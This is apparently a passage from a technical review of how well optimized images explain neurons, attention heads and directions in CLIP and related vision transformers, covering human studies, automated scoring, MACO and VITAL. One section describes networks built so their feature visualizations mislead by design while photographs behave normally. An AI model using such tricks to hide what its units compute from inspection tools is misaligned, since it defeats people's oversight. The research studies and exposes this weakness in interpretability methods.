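Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing first a layer and then a unit within it. In the transformers, they drew only from the feed-forward layers, as Ghiasi and colleagues advised.

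Each trial showed nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it weakly or negatively. The references were either ImageNet photographs or optimized images. Between the two sets were two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. The participant chose the one that better matched the strongly activating set, and a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. Participants also rated their confidence and learned after each trial whether they had been right.

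For each network and type of reference image, the researchers recruited online workers until 63 had passed the quality checks. Each worker completed 40 real trials, which gave 30 answers per unit. The full dataset has more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks.

With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time on every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units clearly easier to understand. In the CLIP transformer, randomly drawn feed-forward neurons therefore respond to something people can often recognise from photographs. These results don't establish whether people could also recognise it from optimized images.

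The closest available evidence on optimized images comes from the CLIP ResNet-50, which the researchers tested with both photographs and optimized images. They published its two scores only in a bar chart, without exact values. With photographs it scored about 80%, like the other networks. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs for all seven convolutional networks, including this one. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) plots the same data, and its chart shows the seven scores for optimized images at roughly 55% to 75%. The CLIP ResNet-50 scored significantly lower than the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

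That robust network did better with optimized images than every other network except GoogLeNet, where the difference was not significant. This fits the smoothing explanation, because robust training makes the network itself less sensitive to fine patterns, while added noise hides that sensitivity only during optimization. Even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful than optimized images.

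A high score with photographs doesn't reliably predict a high score with optimized images. The correlation between the two was 0.11 across the units of the CLIP ResNet-50, which was not significant, and 0.37 for GoogLeNet. The CLIP transformer's 80% with photographs therefore can't replace the missing score for its optimized images.

Participants' more confident answers were more often correct on almost every network with photographs, but on at most two networks with optimized images. A person can find an optimized image easy to interpret and still be wrong about which photographs activate the unit.

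The scores also depend on how extreme the two test photographs are. The researchers repeated the task for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP version with test photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. When the references were photographs, accuracy fell sharply at that first step. When the references were optimized images, accuracy fell close to chance, though the researchers tried this harder version only for the ordinary ResNet-50. The optimized images may therefore help people predict little beyond what a unit does at its extremes.

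### Which CLIP weights the experiment used

The CLIP transformer in this experiment almost certainly used OpenCLIP weights, because the paper cites only OpenCLIP for it and describes the training data as 400 million LAION samples. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel), a preprint of the 2024 paper, lists the model as ViT-B/32. Neither source names the exact weights file.

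The origin of the CLIP ResNet-50 is less certain because the 2023 paper cites both OpenCLIP and OpenAI for it. The paper lists LAION as the training data for both CLIP models, but OpenAI's private training set also had 400 million pairs, so the size doesn't identify which dataset was used. A comparison of the two CLIP networks may therefore reflect differences in training data as well as architecture.

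### Interpretability and depth

In the two CLIP networks, people understood units in later layers better than units in early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores within each layer, using photographs as references, and computed the rank correlation with the layer's position:

| Network | Training | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | CLIP | 0.64 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.26 |
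| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.16 |

Only the two CLIP correlations were statistically significant. The researchers suggested that training on a very large dataset may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. The supposed neurons for death and music, both in a late layer, fit this pattern.

The paper reports no significance test for the difference between the two correlations, 0.64 and 0.26. If the units came from both linear layers in each of the transformer's 12 blocks, each correlation is based on 24 layers, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. CLIP and ImageNet training also differ in more than the amount of data, so even a real difference would not show that scale caused it.

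### Scoring images without people

The 2024 study replaced the human participant with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgments. For each of the two test photographs q, it computes

d(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

It then converts the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

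p = σ( α [ d(q⁺) − d(q⁻) ] )

Here q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more, q⁻ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant α controls how quickly p approaches 0 or 1. The researchers fitted only this parameter, using 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's final score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

With photographs as references, this score correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, where random variation in the human answers limits the possible correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to predict which units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest to understand, and tested those units on 236 new participants. The participants did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

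Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored all units outside the first and last layers of 835 networks, again with photographs as references. Among the nine networks from the human experiment, the CLIP ViT-B/32 had the lowest average score and the CLIP ResNet-50 had the second highest, after GoogLeNet, so CLIP training by itself doesn't make a network's units easy or hard to understand. The other networks include at least one more OpenCLIP transformer, a ViT-B/16, but its makers had trained it further on ImageNet, which may have changed its neurons.

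The program can also score optimized images. With no change to its settings, its average scores for the convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human scores. This check included no transformers because the human data for optimized images doesn't cover them. It also compared averages for whole networks, which are easier to predict than the scores of single neurons.

Using DreamSim on CLIP transformers carries another risk, because DreamSim is built from vision networks, some of them trained in the style of CLIP. It might score an optimized image as similar to a photograph because both activate the same CLIP features, even when a person would see no resemblance. Comparing its scores with a sample of human answers would show whether this happens.

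Testing the transformer images on people would be affordable. At the study's rate of $2.79 per participant, 63 participants would cost about $176, not counting fees and workers who fail the checks. Generating nine optimized images for each of 84 neurons would take up to 19 hours on one consumer graphics card, at the recipe's maximum of 90 seconds per image.

The task would need one adjustment for feed-forward expansion neurons because it also shows images that minimize the unit's activation. GELU keeps a neuron's activation from going much below zero, and many unrelated images come close to that minimum, so the researcher would learn little about the neuron from an image optimized to reach it. They could leave out the minimizing images or measure the activation before GELU.

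### Optimized images that mislead by design

Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which the optimized images have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs.

The first method adds a small circuit to Inception V1. A new output unit receives signals from two other units, for example one that responds to feathers and one that responds to donuts. A small classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or an image under optimization. It blocks the donut signal for photographs and the feather signal for optimized images. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in any real photograph, but activation maximization produces a picture of a donut.

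The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers installed such circuits throughout the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the circuit let them make a unit's optimized image show any pattern they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*.

The second method needs no classifier. It adds an extra term to a unit's output, with a threshold set so high that no photograph in the training set reaches it. The term is therefore zero on photographs, and the network behaves as before. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so during optimization the extra term becomes active and dominates the unit's output. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the researchers made the optimized images of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

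There is no reason to think that OpenAI or the makers of OpenCLIP built such circuits into their models, but both tricks rely on properties that ordinary networks can have. The first works because an image under optimization is easy to tell from a photograph, especially with heavy noise added, and the second because optimization pushes activations beyond the range that photographs produce. A trained network could respond differently in these conditions without being designed to. Geirhos and colleagues found that the unmodified Inception V1 processes optimized images and photographs differently through most of its layers.

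A researcher could make the same comparison on a CLIP transformer, using the activations in each block before layer 10 for the skull image made for the supposed death neuron, the photographs of zombies and skeletons that activate the neuron most, and some unrelated photographs. If the skull image's activations are no more similar to those of the zombie and skeleton photographs than to those of the unrelated ones, the image activates the neuron through different processing in the earlier blocks, and its legibility is weak evidence about how the neuron responds to photographs. Repeating the comparison on images made with different amounts of noise would also show whether noise makes the optimized images' activations more or less like those of photographs.

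## Attention components and the residual stream

Ghiasi and colleagues included some of the noisy images they obtained for queries, keys and values. They wrote in the caption that early and deep layers cannot be distinguished from the images, but in the main text they called the problem more extreme in deeper layers.

An appendix shows failures on the input to the attention layers, which is the residual stream as it enters a block. The researchers don't specify whether they read it before or after layer normalization. Each optimized image appears next to the ImageNet validation photograph that most activates the same coordinate. They judged the images from early layers roughly meaningful and those from deeper layers much harder to interpret.

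These failures may not apply to CLIP. Neither caption names a model, the paper's default is a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet, and the CLIP galleries show feed-forward neurons. The evidence is a few chosen examples, probably from one classifier, with no count of successes and failures. CLIP's encoders have nearly the same architecture, so similar noise is plausible. But nobody appears to have published these images for CLIP's queries, keys, values or residual coordinates.

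### Too many features for 768 coordinates

Ghiasi and colleagues attributed the noise to many features sharing few coordinates. Outside the feed-forward expansion, each token has only 768 coordinates, so each one may carry parts of many unrelated features, which the optimized image mixes together. They suggested that early layers have fewer features to store, which would explain why images from those layers are partly meaningful.

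Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. It may well occur in these layers, but mixing subjects is probably not enough to make an image illegible, because CLIP's expansion neurons mix subjects too. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces how expansion neurons in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 influence the image embedding. Their direct contributions hardly vary between images, so the study follows the route through later attention heads:

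effect = Σ (pᵢ aᵢ) · P W w

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, and w is the vector through which the neuron writes to the residual stream. In a later head, aᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to token i, and the matrix W transforms what the head passes on. P maps the result into the embedding. The sum runs over all tokens and all later heads. The researchers approximated each neuron's effect by a single direction in the embedding, then described that direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings.

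They found that neurons often correspond to several unrelated subjects. For example, the descriptions of one layer-9 neuron include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", as well as a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. A sceptic could argue that these are related because they are all luxuries, as Ghiasi et al. grouped loudspeakers and record players under music.

A test with generated pictures gives firmer evidence. The researchers collected words linked to the wrong class through shared neurons and used them to generate pictures of dogs. CLIP labelled an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures "deer" rather than "dog", compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. The overlap of subjects within neurons can therefore change the model's output.

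Nobody has published optimized images of these neurons, so the comparison with the legible images is indirect. The amount of mixing could also matter. Each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images, while a coordinate in a narrower layer may respond slightly to almost everything. But the expansion is only four times as wide, so if a layer stored 10,000 features evenly, each coordinate would hold about 3 in the expansion and 13 elsewhere. It isn't obvious why that difference would turn a recognisable skull into static.

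*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* also reports superposition in CLIP's feed-forward layers, but its "neurons" are the 1,024 output coordinates of each feed-forward layer in ViT-L/14, taken after the layer projects back to the model's normal width. One coordinate in block 16 responded strongly to circles and squares and weakly to a lone triangle. This is evidence that features mix in a narrow layer like the ones that produced noise, but it doesn't show how much they mix in the expansion neurons.

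The study also found a weak correlation between superposition and CLIP's confusion of features, but its superposition score can't distinguish neurons that respond to both features from neurons that respond to only one. For two features such as "red" and "square", the score adds up both features' shares of each neuron's top images. One neuron that responds only to red and another that responds only to squares therefore get the same total as two neurons that respond equally to both.

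Ghiasi's group also tested the small transformer DeiT-tiny, whose expansion layer has 768 neurons, the same number as the layers that failed in ViT-B/16. They listed DeiT among the models that validate their method. If the DeiT-tiny images are legible, a width of 768 can't by itself explain the failure. But a small network may store fewer features, so this comparison doesn't rule out crowding.

### Coordinates that have no meaning of their own

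Another possible explanation is that a single coordinate of a query, key or value is an arbitrary thing to visualize. A head uses queries and keys only through their dot product. Multiply every query q by an invertible matrix A and every key k by the inverse of A's transpose, and the dot product stays the same:

(Aq) · ((Aᵀ)⁻¹k) = q · k

For example, the dot product of q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) is 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still 5. The first coordinate of the query changes from 1 to −2, but the attention pattern stays the same. Values can also be transformed without affecting the output, because the output matrix that follows can undo any invertible change.

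Two networks could therefore give identical outputs for every image and still produce different optimized images for "query coordinate 17". GELU acts on each expansion neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' coordinates before the GELU would change what the network computes. Training can therefore favor aligning features with individual expansion neurons, but it has no comparable tendency to align them with individual query coordinates.

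This argument is exact for queries, keys and values, and nearly exact for the residual stream. A rotation that preserves the mean of a token's coordinates leaves layer normalization intact, and later weights can absorb its separate scaling of each coordinate. The architecture therefore gives no individual residual coordinate a special role, though training may still do so.

An arbitrary coordinate should be about as legible as a random direction in the same layer. In 768 dimensions, the typical overlap between a random direction and any one feature's vector is 1/√768, or about 0.04. Maximizing such a direction could combine small responses to many features without favouring any of them. There is therefore little reason to expect a single recognisable subject, though the result won't necessarily look like noise.

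The missing GELU may also cause problems in the sum over patches because a query coordinate, unlike an expansion neuron, can be strongly negative in one patch and cancel a positive response in another. A researcher could test this by summing only the positive values.

The failed images don't show whether the problem is crowding or arbitrary coordinates, because the expansion is both wider than the other layers and the only one with a GELU. Optimizing images for random directions in the 3,072-dimensional expansion would help distinguish the two, because these directions keep the layer's width but aren't aligned with its neurons. If they produce noise while the neurons produce legible images, alignment matters and width alone isn't enough.

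### Skip connections

Ghiasi and colleagues noted that skip connections can carry a coordinate's activation from one layer to the next, so that images for the same coordinate look alike at different depths. They offered this as an explanation for the resemblance, not for the noise.

When a token enters the last block of ViT-B/16, each coordinate of its residual stream is the sum of a starting value and 22 additions, two from each earlier block. Images for the same coordinate, such as coordinate 100, may look alike in neighbouring blocks because they target nearly the same sum. Queries, keys and values do not carry over from block to block in this way, since each block computes them with its own matrices.

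Skip connections could also contribute to noise by giving the optimizer a short route from the pixels to the target. The patch embedding is a linear map, so this route would push every patch towards the same small pattern, whatever the later blocks compute. But if this were the main cause of the noise, early layers should be noisiest, because the patch embedding makes up the largest share of the residual stream there. Ghiasi's group found the opposite for attention inputs. A researcher could remove the route by targeting only what one block adds to the residual stream.

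### A few very large tokens

Some patch tokens in CLIP grow far larger than the rest and could dominate a sum over patches. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the cause in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the large tokens appeared after the feed-forward part of layer 6, mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer seemed to drive them.

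The researchers looked for the neurons responsible in the layers before the large tokens emerge. They averaged each neuron's activation over the positions of those tokens and called the ten neurons with the highest averages register neurons. They then copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero elsewhere, which moved the large token to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons did not move the token, even at equally high activations.

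The network's accuracy depends on having these large values in some token, though it need not be an image token. Silencing the register neurons lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, while moving the large values to an extra token outside the image left accuracy at 71.3%.

The register neurons write especially strongly to a few residual coordinates, including 579 and 408, so coordinates are not interchangeable in the trained network even if they are in the architecture. Suppose that 192 ordinary patches each have a value of 0.5 at such a coordinate and four large tokens each have 50. The ordinary patches contribute 96 to the sum, and the large tokens contribute 200. Raising every ordinary patch by 10% adds only 9.6, while turning one of them into a large token adds 49.5. An image optimized for this coordinate might therefore show how to trigger large tokens but reveal little about the network's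 visual features.

Large tokens also lose much of the information about their own patch. Jiang and colleagues showed this on OpenAI's CLIP with photographs of objects that had misleading words written on them. The words fooled the model 50.5% of the time. Moving large tokens onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text in the image (7.6%). If a patch becomes a large token during optimization, its pixels may therefore have little influence on later layers.

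This can explain at most part of the noise. In this model, the large tokens appear only from layer 6 onwards, and the strong weights affect only certain coordinates. Layer normalization removes most differences in the tokens' overall size before queries, keys and values are computed. In OpenCLIP, the value projection also filters out much of the background noise associated with large tokens.

The timing varies between models. According to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), very large tokens in CLIP's ViT-L/14 attend mainly to the class token and themselves in layers 9 and 10, then attract much of the attention from all tokens in layers 11 to 13. Neither study measured the tokens in an optimized image. A researcher could test the explanation directly by recording how much each patch contributes during optimization, then repeating the run with the large values moved outside the image.

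For register neurons, an illegible image could be the correct result. They are feed-forward expansion neurons with the same GELU as the rest, but they create high-norm tokens rather than detect a particular image feature. Only ten of the 36,864 expansion neurons are register neurons, so they would explain few failures in a random sample.

### Maximizing a whole attention head

A head is a more natural target than one of its coordinates, but it has no single activation. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write a head's output at the class token as

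o = Σ αᵢ W zᵢ

where zᵢ is the input vector of token i, αᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to token i, and W combines the value and output matrices. A researcher could maximize the size of o, its projection on a direction, or some part of the attention pattern.

The size of the head's output, ‖o‖, does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside the head. But a head that distinguishes colours might give equally large outputs for red and blue images. Activation maximization would then show only one colour, unless repeated runs produced different colours. The head may also add nearly the same vector for every image, so the researcher should first subtract its average output on photographs.

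Maximizing the projection u · o avoids this ambiguity by fixing a direction u. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) offers one way to choose u, by applying singular value decomposition to a head's weight matrix W. This gives separate input and output directions, ranked by strength, which the method matches to concepts described in words. Changing the coordinates inside the head doesn't change W, so its singular directions stay the same too, except that their signs are arbitrary and directions of equal strength aren't unique. They are therefore better-defined targets than single value coordinates.

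Maximizing attention would show which patches a head attends to, but not what information it passes on. The method used for neurons has to change because the attention weights from one token always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Instead, one could maximize the weight on a chosen patch or the dot product of a query and a key before normalization. The weight on a patch can also rise because the other patches match less well, so the image may partly show features to which the head gives little weight.

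Researchers who study language models face similar difficulties. According to a Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads, heads are harder to visualize than neurons because they work in many dimensions, depend on the whole context, and combine one circuit that chooses tokens with another that moves information.

No published study appears to have evaluated activation maximization on whole CLIP heads. The nearest attempt is a code release, zer0int's *Head-Hunter* (2025). Its description lists "Attention Head Max Visualization" for finding and ranking CLIP heads, and its topic labels include gradient ascent. The description omits what the program maximizes, which weights it uses, and any measure of legibility. ViT-B/16 has only 144 heads, so optimizing one image for each would take less than four hours at 90 seconds per image.

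### What other methods have found about CLIP's heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used text-based decomposition to interpret many of CLIP's attention heads without optimizing any images. They studied OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B. Apart from adjustments for normalization, the image embedding is a sum of contributions from every layer, so they could replace some contributions with their averages over ImageNet and measure how much accuracy fell.

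Replacing the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total. Feed-forward neurons still matter because they change the inputs to these heads.

A head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can compare it with descriptions. The researchers' algorithm, TextSpan, chooses from a pool of 3,498 descriptions, mostly generated with ChatGPT. It works as follows:

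1. Record the head's contributions for many real images.
2. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution, and choose the description whose scores vary most between images.
3. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's contributions for four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "red" points along (1, 0), "scarlet" along (0.9, 0.1) and "striped" along (0, 1). The variances of their scores are 4.5, 3.65 and 0.5, so the algorithm picks "red". Removing that direction reduces the variance for "scarlet" to 0.005, so the algorithm picks "striped" next. This keeps near-synonyms from filling the list.

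Some heads in ViT-L/14 had descriptions that shared a theme. For one head in layer 22, the top five were all about colour, including "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Image with a red color". The descriptions for other heads were about shapes, textures, numbers of objects or places. Accuracy was still 72.77% when the researchers replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and every other contribution with its average.

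An intervention supports some of these labels. The Waterbirds dataset places water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and CLIP often judges the bird by its background. The researchers removed the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as detecting location. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In ViT-H/14, accuracy rose less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

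Later studies extended this work. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) examined how consistently a head's descriptions fit one concept in six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used an extended TextSpan to search ViT-L/14 for heads that carry demographic bias. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that use misleading text and located heads that carry written text to the class token, in the later half of the layers.

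TextSpan describes how a head's output varies across existing photographs, using only the descriptions in its pool. Activation maximization instead changes an image to push a head's response to an extreme, and can produce patterns that no photograph or description contains. Optimizing an image for a head with a clear text label could therefore still give an illegible result.

The labels could still help test optimized images. One layer-23 head has "Image with six subjects" among its top descriptions. A researcher could optimize an image to maximize the head's projection on that description, then ask people who haven't seen the label what the image contains. If they report six of something, the image matches the label.

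Some heads did not get a coherent list of descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues suggested that some heads may have no single role, that some may work only in combination with others, or that the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right ones. Optimized images could help check the last possibility, since they don't depend on sentences written in advance.

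## Larger encoders, OpenCLIP weights and other image priors

Ghiasi and colleagues made their legible CLIP neuron images from two base-size encoders with unidentified weights. If the method reveals something general about CLIP transformers, it should also work on larger encoders and on models trained on other data. The content of an image should also stay the same under a different image prior, because content that appears under only one prior may come more from the prior than from the neuron.

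### A gallery for one layer of ViT-L/14

The largest public collection of neuron images comes from one developer, zer0int. Users of zer0int's code can choose the optimizer and whether to target one neuron or many at once. The code loads its weights from OpenAI's package, so anyone who wanted images from an OpenCLIP encoder would have to adapt it.

The gallery covers layer 20 of the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14, which divides an image into 576 patches, compared with 196 for ViT-B/16. Hugging Face, which hosts the gallery, lists it with about 4,100 rows and a last update in November 2024. The row count supports the earlier reading that the gallery has one image and one caption for every expansion neuron in the layer. The images presumably come from zer0int's code, and the captions from an automatic captioning program.

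Some captions name an object, such as the spider mentioned earlier. Another mentions words in the image: "a digital image of a colorful background with the words the word love". A third, in zer0int's file, describes only colour and pattern: "a close up of a very colorful background with lots of small objects". If that caption is accurate, the image probably isn't legible, since images from many neurons could fit the same description.

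All three captions mention bright colours, which probably come from the optimization and not from the neurons. The word "love" may not reflect the neuron either. CLIP responds to written words, so a neuron for one is plausible, but captioning programs learn from pictures that have a subject and tend to name one even when there is none. The garbled wording suggests that the program handled this image poorly.

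zer0int's gallery has no scores, so it can't show what share of the neurons gave legible images. It seems to avoid selection within the layer, but the layer itself may be a favourable one. Layer 20 holds about 4% of the encoder's expansion neurons and lies near the end of the network, where people understood the units of CLIP networks best in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues.

A researcher could easily automate a test of the captions. ImageNet includes photographs of several kinds of spider, so the researcher could check whether the "spider" neuron responds more strongly to them than to the other photographs. Repeating this for every caption that names an ImageNet class would give a success rate for the layer. The researcher would also need a baseline, such as the success rate after randomly reassigning the captions to other neurons.

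### OpenCLIP

No optimized neuron images from OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, H/14, g/14 or bigG/14 appear to be public. At the base size, the only public images that might come from OpenCLIP weights are in the galleries by Ghiasi and colleagues, but these could instead come from OpenAI's weights.

Researchers have studied several of these encoders in other ways, often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* provides eight autoencoders for different layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, each trained on 1.2 billion tokens. The paper illustrates a direction in layer 20 with the nine LAION images that activate it most.

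Because LAION is public, a researcher can search the collection that an OpenCLIP model learned from, including posters, screenshots and other images that are rare in ImageNet. Judging legibility requires both training images and optimized images. The training images are easier to get for OpenCLIP than for OpenAI's CLIP, but the optimized images are missing.

*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* examines only the 1,280-dimensional final embedding of the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Its autoencoder learned 163,840 directions from 1.4 million ImageNet images, but about 105,000 of these directions were dead, meaning they almost never became active. The work labels directions and changes them to steer images, so it gives no evidence about neurons inside the encoder.

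A single optimized image may represent many CLIP features poorly. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows top-activating photographs for ViT-B/32 and describes the network's own features as polysemantic. However, some of the study's autoencoders are for the feed-forward output, so the features it describes may be those 768 coordinates rather than the 3,072 expansion neurons.

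### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

The neuron recipe used on CLIP adjusts pixels directly and relies on random alterations and a smoothness penalty. Fel, Boissin and colleagues proposed a different prior in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (MACO). They compared the average Fourier spectrum of ImageNet photographs with that of images optimized for a vision transformer's class outputs. The optimized images had far more energy in fine detail, even when made with the older Fourier method, which favours coarse patterns. The researchers did not see this excess in older convolutional networks.

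In an image's Fourier transform F, the magnitude is a wave's strength and the phase is its offset. MACO computes the average magnitudes r of natural images once and never changes them:

r = E[ |F(x)| ]

It then searches only over the phases φ:

φ* = arg max E[ f( τ( F⁻¹( r · exp(iφ) ) ) ) ]

Here f is the target's activation, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and τ is a random alteration. The finished image is F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ*)).

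Phases can carry a lot of content because they determine where waves reinforce each other. The sum sin(t) + sin(3t)/3 + sin(5t)/5 rises steeply at t = 0, like the edge of an object. Replacing each sine with a cosine changes only the phases, but it turns the edge into a peak.

At each of 256 steps, the program converts the phases into an image, adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and enlarges a random crop that covers about 25% of the image on average. It then runs the crop through the network and uses the gradient to update the phases. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of adjustable values and removes the need to tune a penalty.

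Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's overall contrast, so the optimization can't leave irrelevant areas blank. Fel and colleagues therefore average the pixel gradients over the run and make areas with small gradients transparent. This mask doesn't affect the optimization.

The researchers tested MACO on two transformers, a ViT and FlexiViT, which accepts several patch sizes. Both were ImageNet classifiers rather than CLIP encoders. For each network, they optimized images for 500 classes and ran six other classifiers on them. These classifiers assigned the intended class to 48% to 84% of MACO's images for the ViT, compared with 25% to 62% for the older Fourier method. For FlexiViT, the ranges were 64% to 96% with MACO and 25% to 61% with the Fourier method.

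Other measures improved less. On the ViT, FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images in a network's feature space, fell only from 258 to 242 (lower is better). The paper also shows a few images for internal channels of both transformers, but it reports scores only for class outputs.

In one test, 174 people tried to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more. Seeing MACO's images without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, compared with seeing no optimized images. Images made with the older Fourier method gave no significant benefit. People found the ViT harder to predict than either of the two convolutional networks.

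The statistical analysis assumed that MACO helps all three networks by the same amount. A version that allowed the benefit to differ fitted the data almost as well, so the analysis doesn't establish that MACO helps transformers as much as other networks.

A good prior also can't make up for a poor target. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) applied MACO to several classifiers. For each photograph, they found the six coordinates of the final feature vector that contributed most to the predicted class, then optimized an image to maximize their sum. ResNet-50 assigned the new image to the same class 92% of the time, but a ViT did so only 11%. Using six sparse-autoencoder directions instead of the raw coordinates raised the ViT's figure to 99%.

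The prior was the same in both runs, so the choice of target caused the difference. This agrees with the failures Ghiasi and colleagues reported on narrow layers, and it quantifies them. But the test measures whether the classifier recognises the image, not whether a person does. Six raw coordinates may also carry only a small part of the evidence for a class, while six learned directions carry most of it.

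Shallow layers may be easier to visualize. Zhu and Cangelosi used the older Fourier method on single coordinates of the residual stream in the first five layers of a ViT-B/16 classifier. They obtained dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers and more complex patterns by layer 5.

### MACO applied to SigLIP

SigLIP, a relative of CLIP from Google, also learns from captioned images, but its loss scores each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) used MACO to optimize images for directions in SigLIP's final layer, which they call concepts, rather than for neurons.

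One sparse autoencoder was trained jointly on SigLIP, an ImageNet ViT, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. Each model has its own encoder into a shared set of 6,144 concepts. To visualize a concept, the program optimizes a separate image for each model to maximize that concept's activation. The autoencoder sets all but the largest concept activations to zero. A zeroed concept has no gradient, so a program that starts from noise may need to use the concept's value before this cut-off.

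The printed examples include curves, crosses, keypads and round objects. Thasarathan and colleagues chose them for display and didn't score the images. Optimized images can add to the evidence from photographs. For example, a concept labelled "brown grass" was active on grass in the photographs, but some of the models' optimized images also contained birds, which suggests that animals influence it too.

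Two other concepts, objects from above and the faces of crowds, resemble two of the five CLIP neurons in the earlier study. The ImageNet ViT and DINOv2 both have these concepts, although neither learned from captions. Captions therefore may not be needed to produce them, though joint training also pushes the three models towards a shared set of concepts. Other concepts are specific to SigLIP and respond to both an object and related text.

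The joint training also limits what can be learned about SigLIP itself from the images. Only 23% of the shared concepts closely matched one from an autoencoder trained on SigLIP alone, so an image for a shared concept may show a direction that depends partly on the other two models.

| Encoder | Optimized images of neurons | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | One apparently complete layer, unscored | Machine-written captions |
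| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and B/32 | Possibly those of Ghiasi and colleagues | Human test with photographs, B/32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | None found | Top LAION images for learned directions |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | None found | Text descriptions of attention heads |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | None found | None found |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | None found | Labelled directions in the final embedding |
| SigLIP | None found | MACO images for learned directions |

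### VITAL: matching real photographs

MACO takes only average wave strengths from natural images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, take much more, by making the network's internal response to the optimized image resemble its response to chosen photographs. The method works as follows:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs of it. For an internal neuron, they are the crops that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
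2. Run the references through the network and record every channel's activation at each position, in four or five layers.
3. Sort each channel's activations by size and average the sorted lists over the references.
4. Start from a random image, run it through the network and sort its activations in the same way.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the difference between the two sorted lists, and repeat from step 4.

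For one channel with n positions, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σ (zₖ − rₖ)²

where zₖ is the k-th smallest activation in the generated image and rₖ is the corresponding average in the references. Sorting discards the positions, so an ear may appear anywhere in the image, but the number of strong activations has to be realistic.

Suppose a channel responds to eyes and its sorted activations average (0, 0, 2, 4) in the references. An image with eyes everywhere might give (3, 3, 4, 4). Its loss is (9 + 9 + 4 + 0)/4 = 5.5, and removing the extra eyes would lower it. The neuron recipe used on CLIP instead rewards a high sum over positions, which is 14 for this image and 6 for the reference average.

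For an internal neuron, Görgün and colleagues multiply every activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target. Without this weighting, the image for a neuron that detects ears would include grass, because grass often appears behind animals. Their method, VITAL, never directly maximizes the target's activation, so it is an alternative to activation maximization.

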